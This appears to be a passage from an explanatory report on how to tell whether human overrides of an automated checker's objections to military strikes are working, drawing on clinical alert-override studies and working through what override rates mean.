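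Patient Safety Solutions' *How Are Alerts in Ambulatory CPOE Doing* (2021) suggests that hospitals review each new alert after one, three and six months, check for intended and unintended effects, and interview the clinicians who see it. *From perception to response*, which covers wearable patient monitors, recommends publishing the numbers behind a predictive value and the method used to decide which alerts were true. For strike objections, "analysts with new imagery confirmed 4 of 50" is much more informative than "8%".

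Besides falling review times and equal treatment of strong and weak objections, several signs would suggest that a veto is failing:

- Auditors find that overrides are wrong about as often as objections in general are right. This means officers are not telling good objections from bad ones.
- Officers miss many of the seeded errors, or catch only the familiar kinds.
- Outside investigators keep confirming harm from strikes to which the checker never objected.
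- More strikes reach commanders through routes that the checker does not cover.
- Planners withdraw a target after an objection and resubmit it with a different description.

An override can look like compliance if someone cancels an order after an alert and then enters it again. Strom's group counted an order as dropped only if the clinician did not re-enter it within ten minutes. At Johns Hopkins Bayview, the researchers could not tell whether prescribers who erased an order later placed it again, so the acceptance rates they reported, though low, may still be overestimates.

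Overall rates can also improve for reasons unrelated to trust. In April 2024 pharmacists in Shanghai revised the rule on children's doses of a nasal spray, and the number of flagged prescriptions for it rose from a handful a month to 3,022 in May. Doctors dropped or changed most of them. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. Over the whole year the share was 33%, but only 24% excluding prescriptions for the spray.

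A low override rate can also be a bad sign. At the low base rate, officers with perfect judgment would override 92% of objections. Officers who overrode only 20% would heed about 434, of which at most 45 could be right, and would therefore cancel at least 389 sound strikes. The rate could also be low because the checker rarely objects, or because planners have learned to leave out details that would trigger it. Auditors therefore need to compare the override rate with the share of objections that are actually wrong. An override rate of 92%, for example, would be alarming if half the objections were right.
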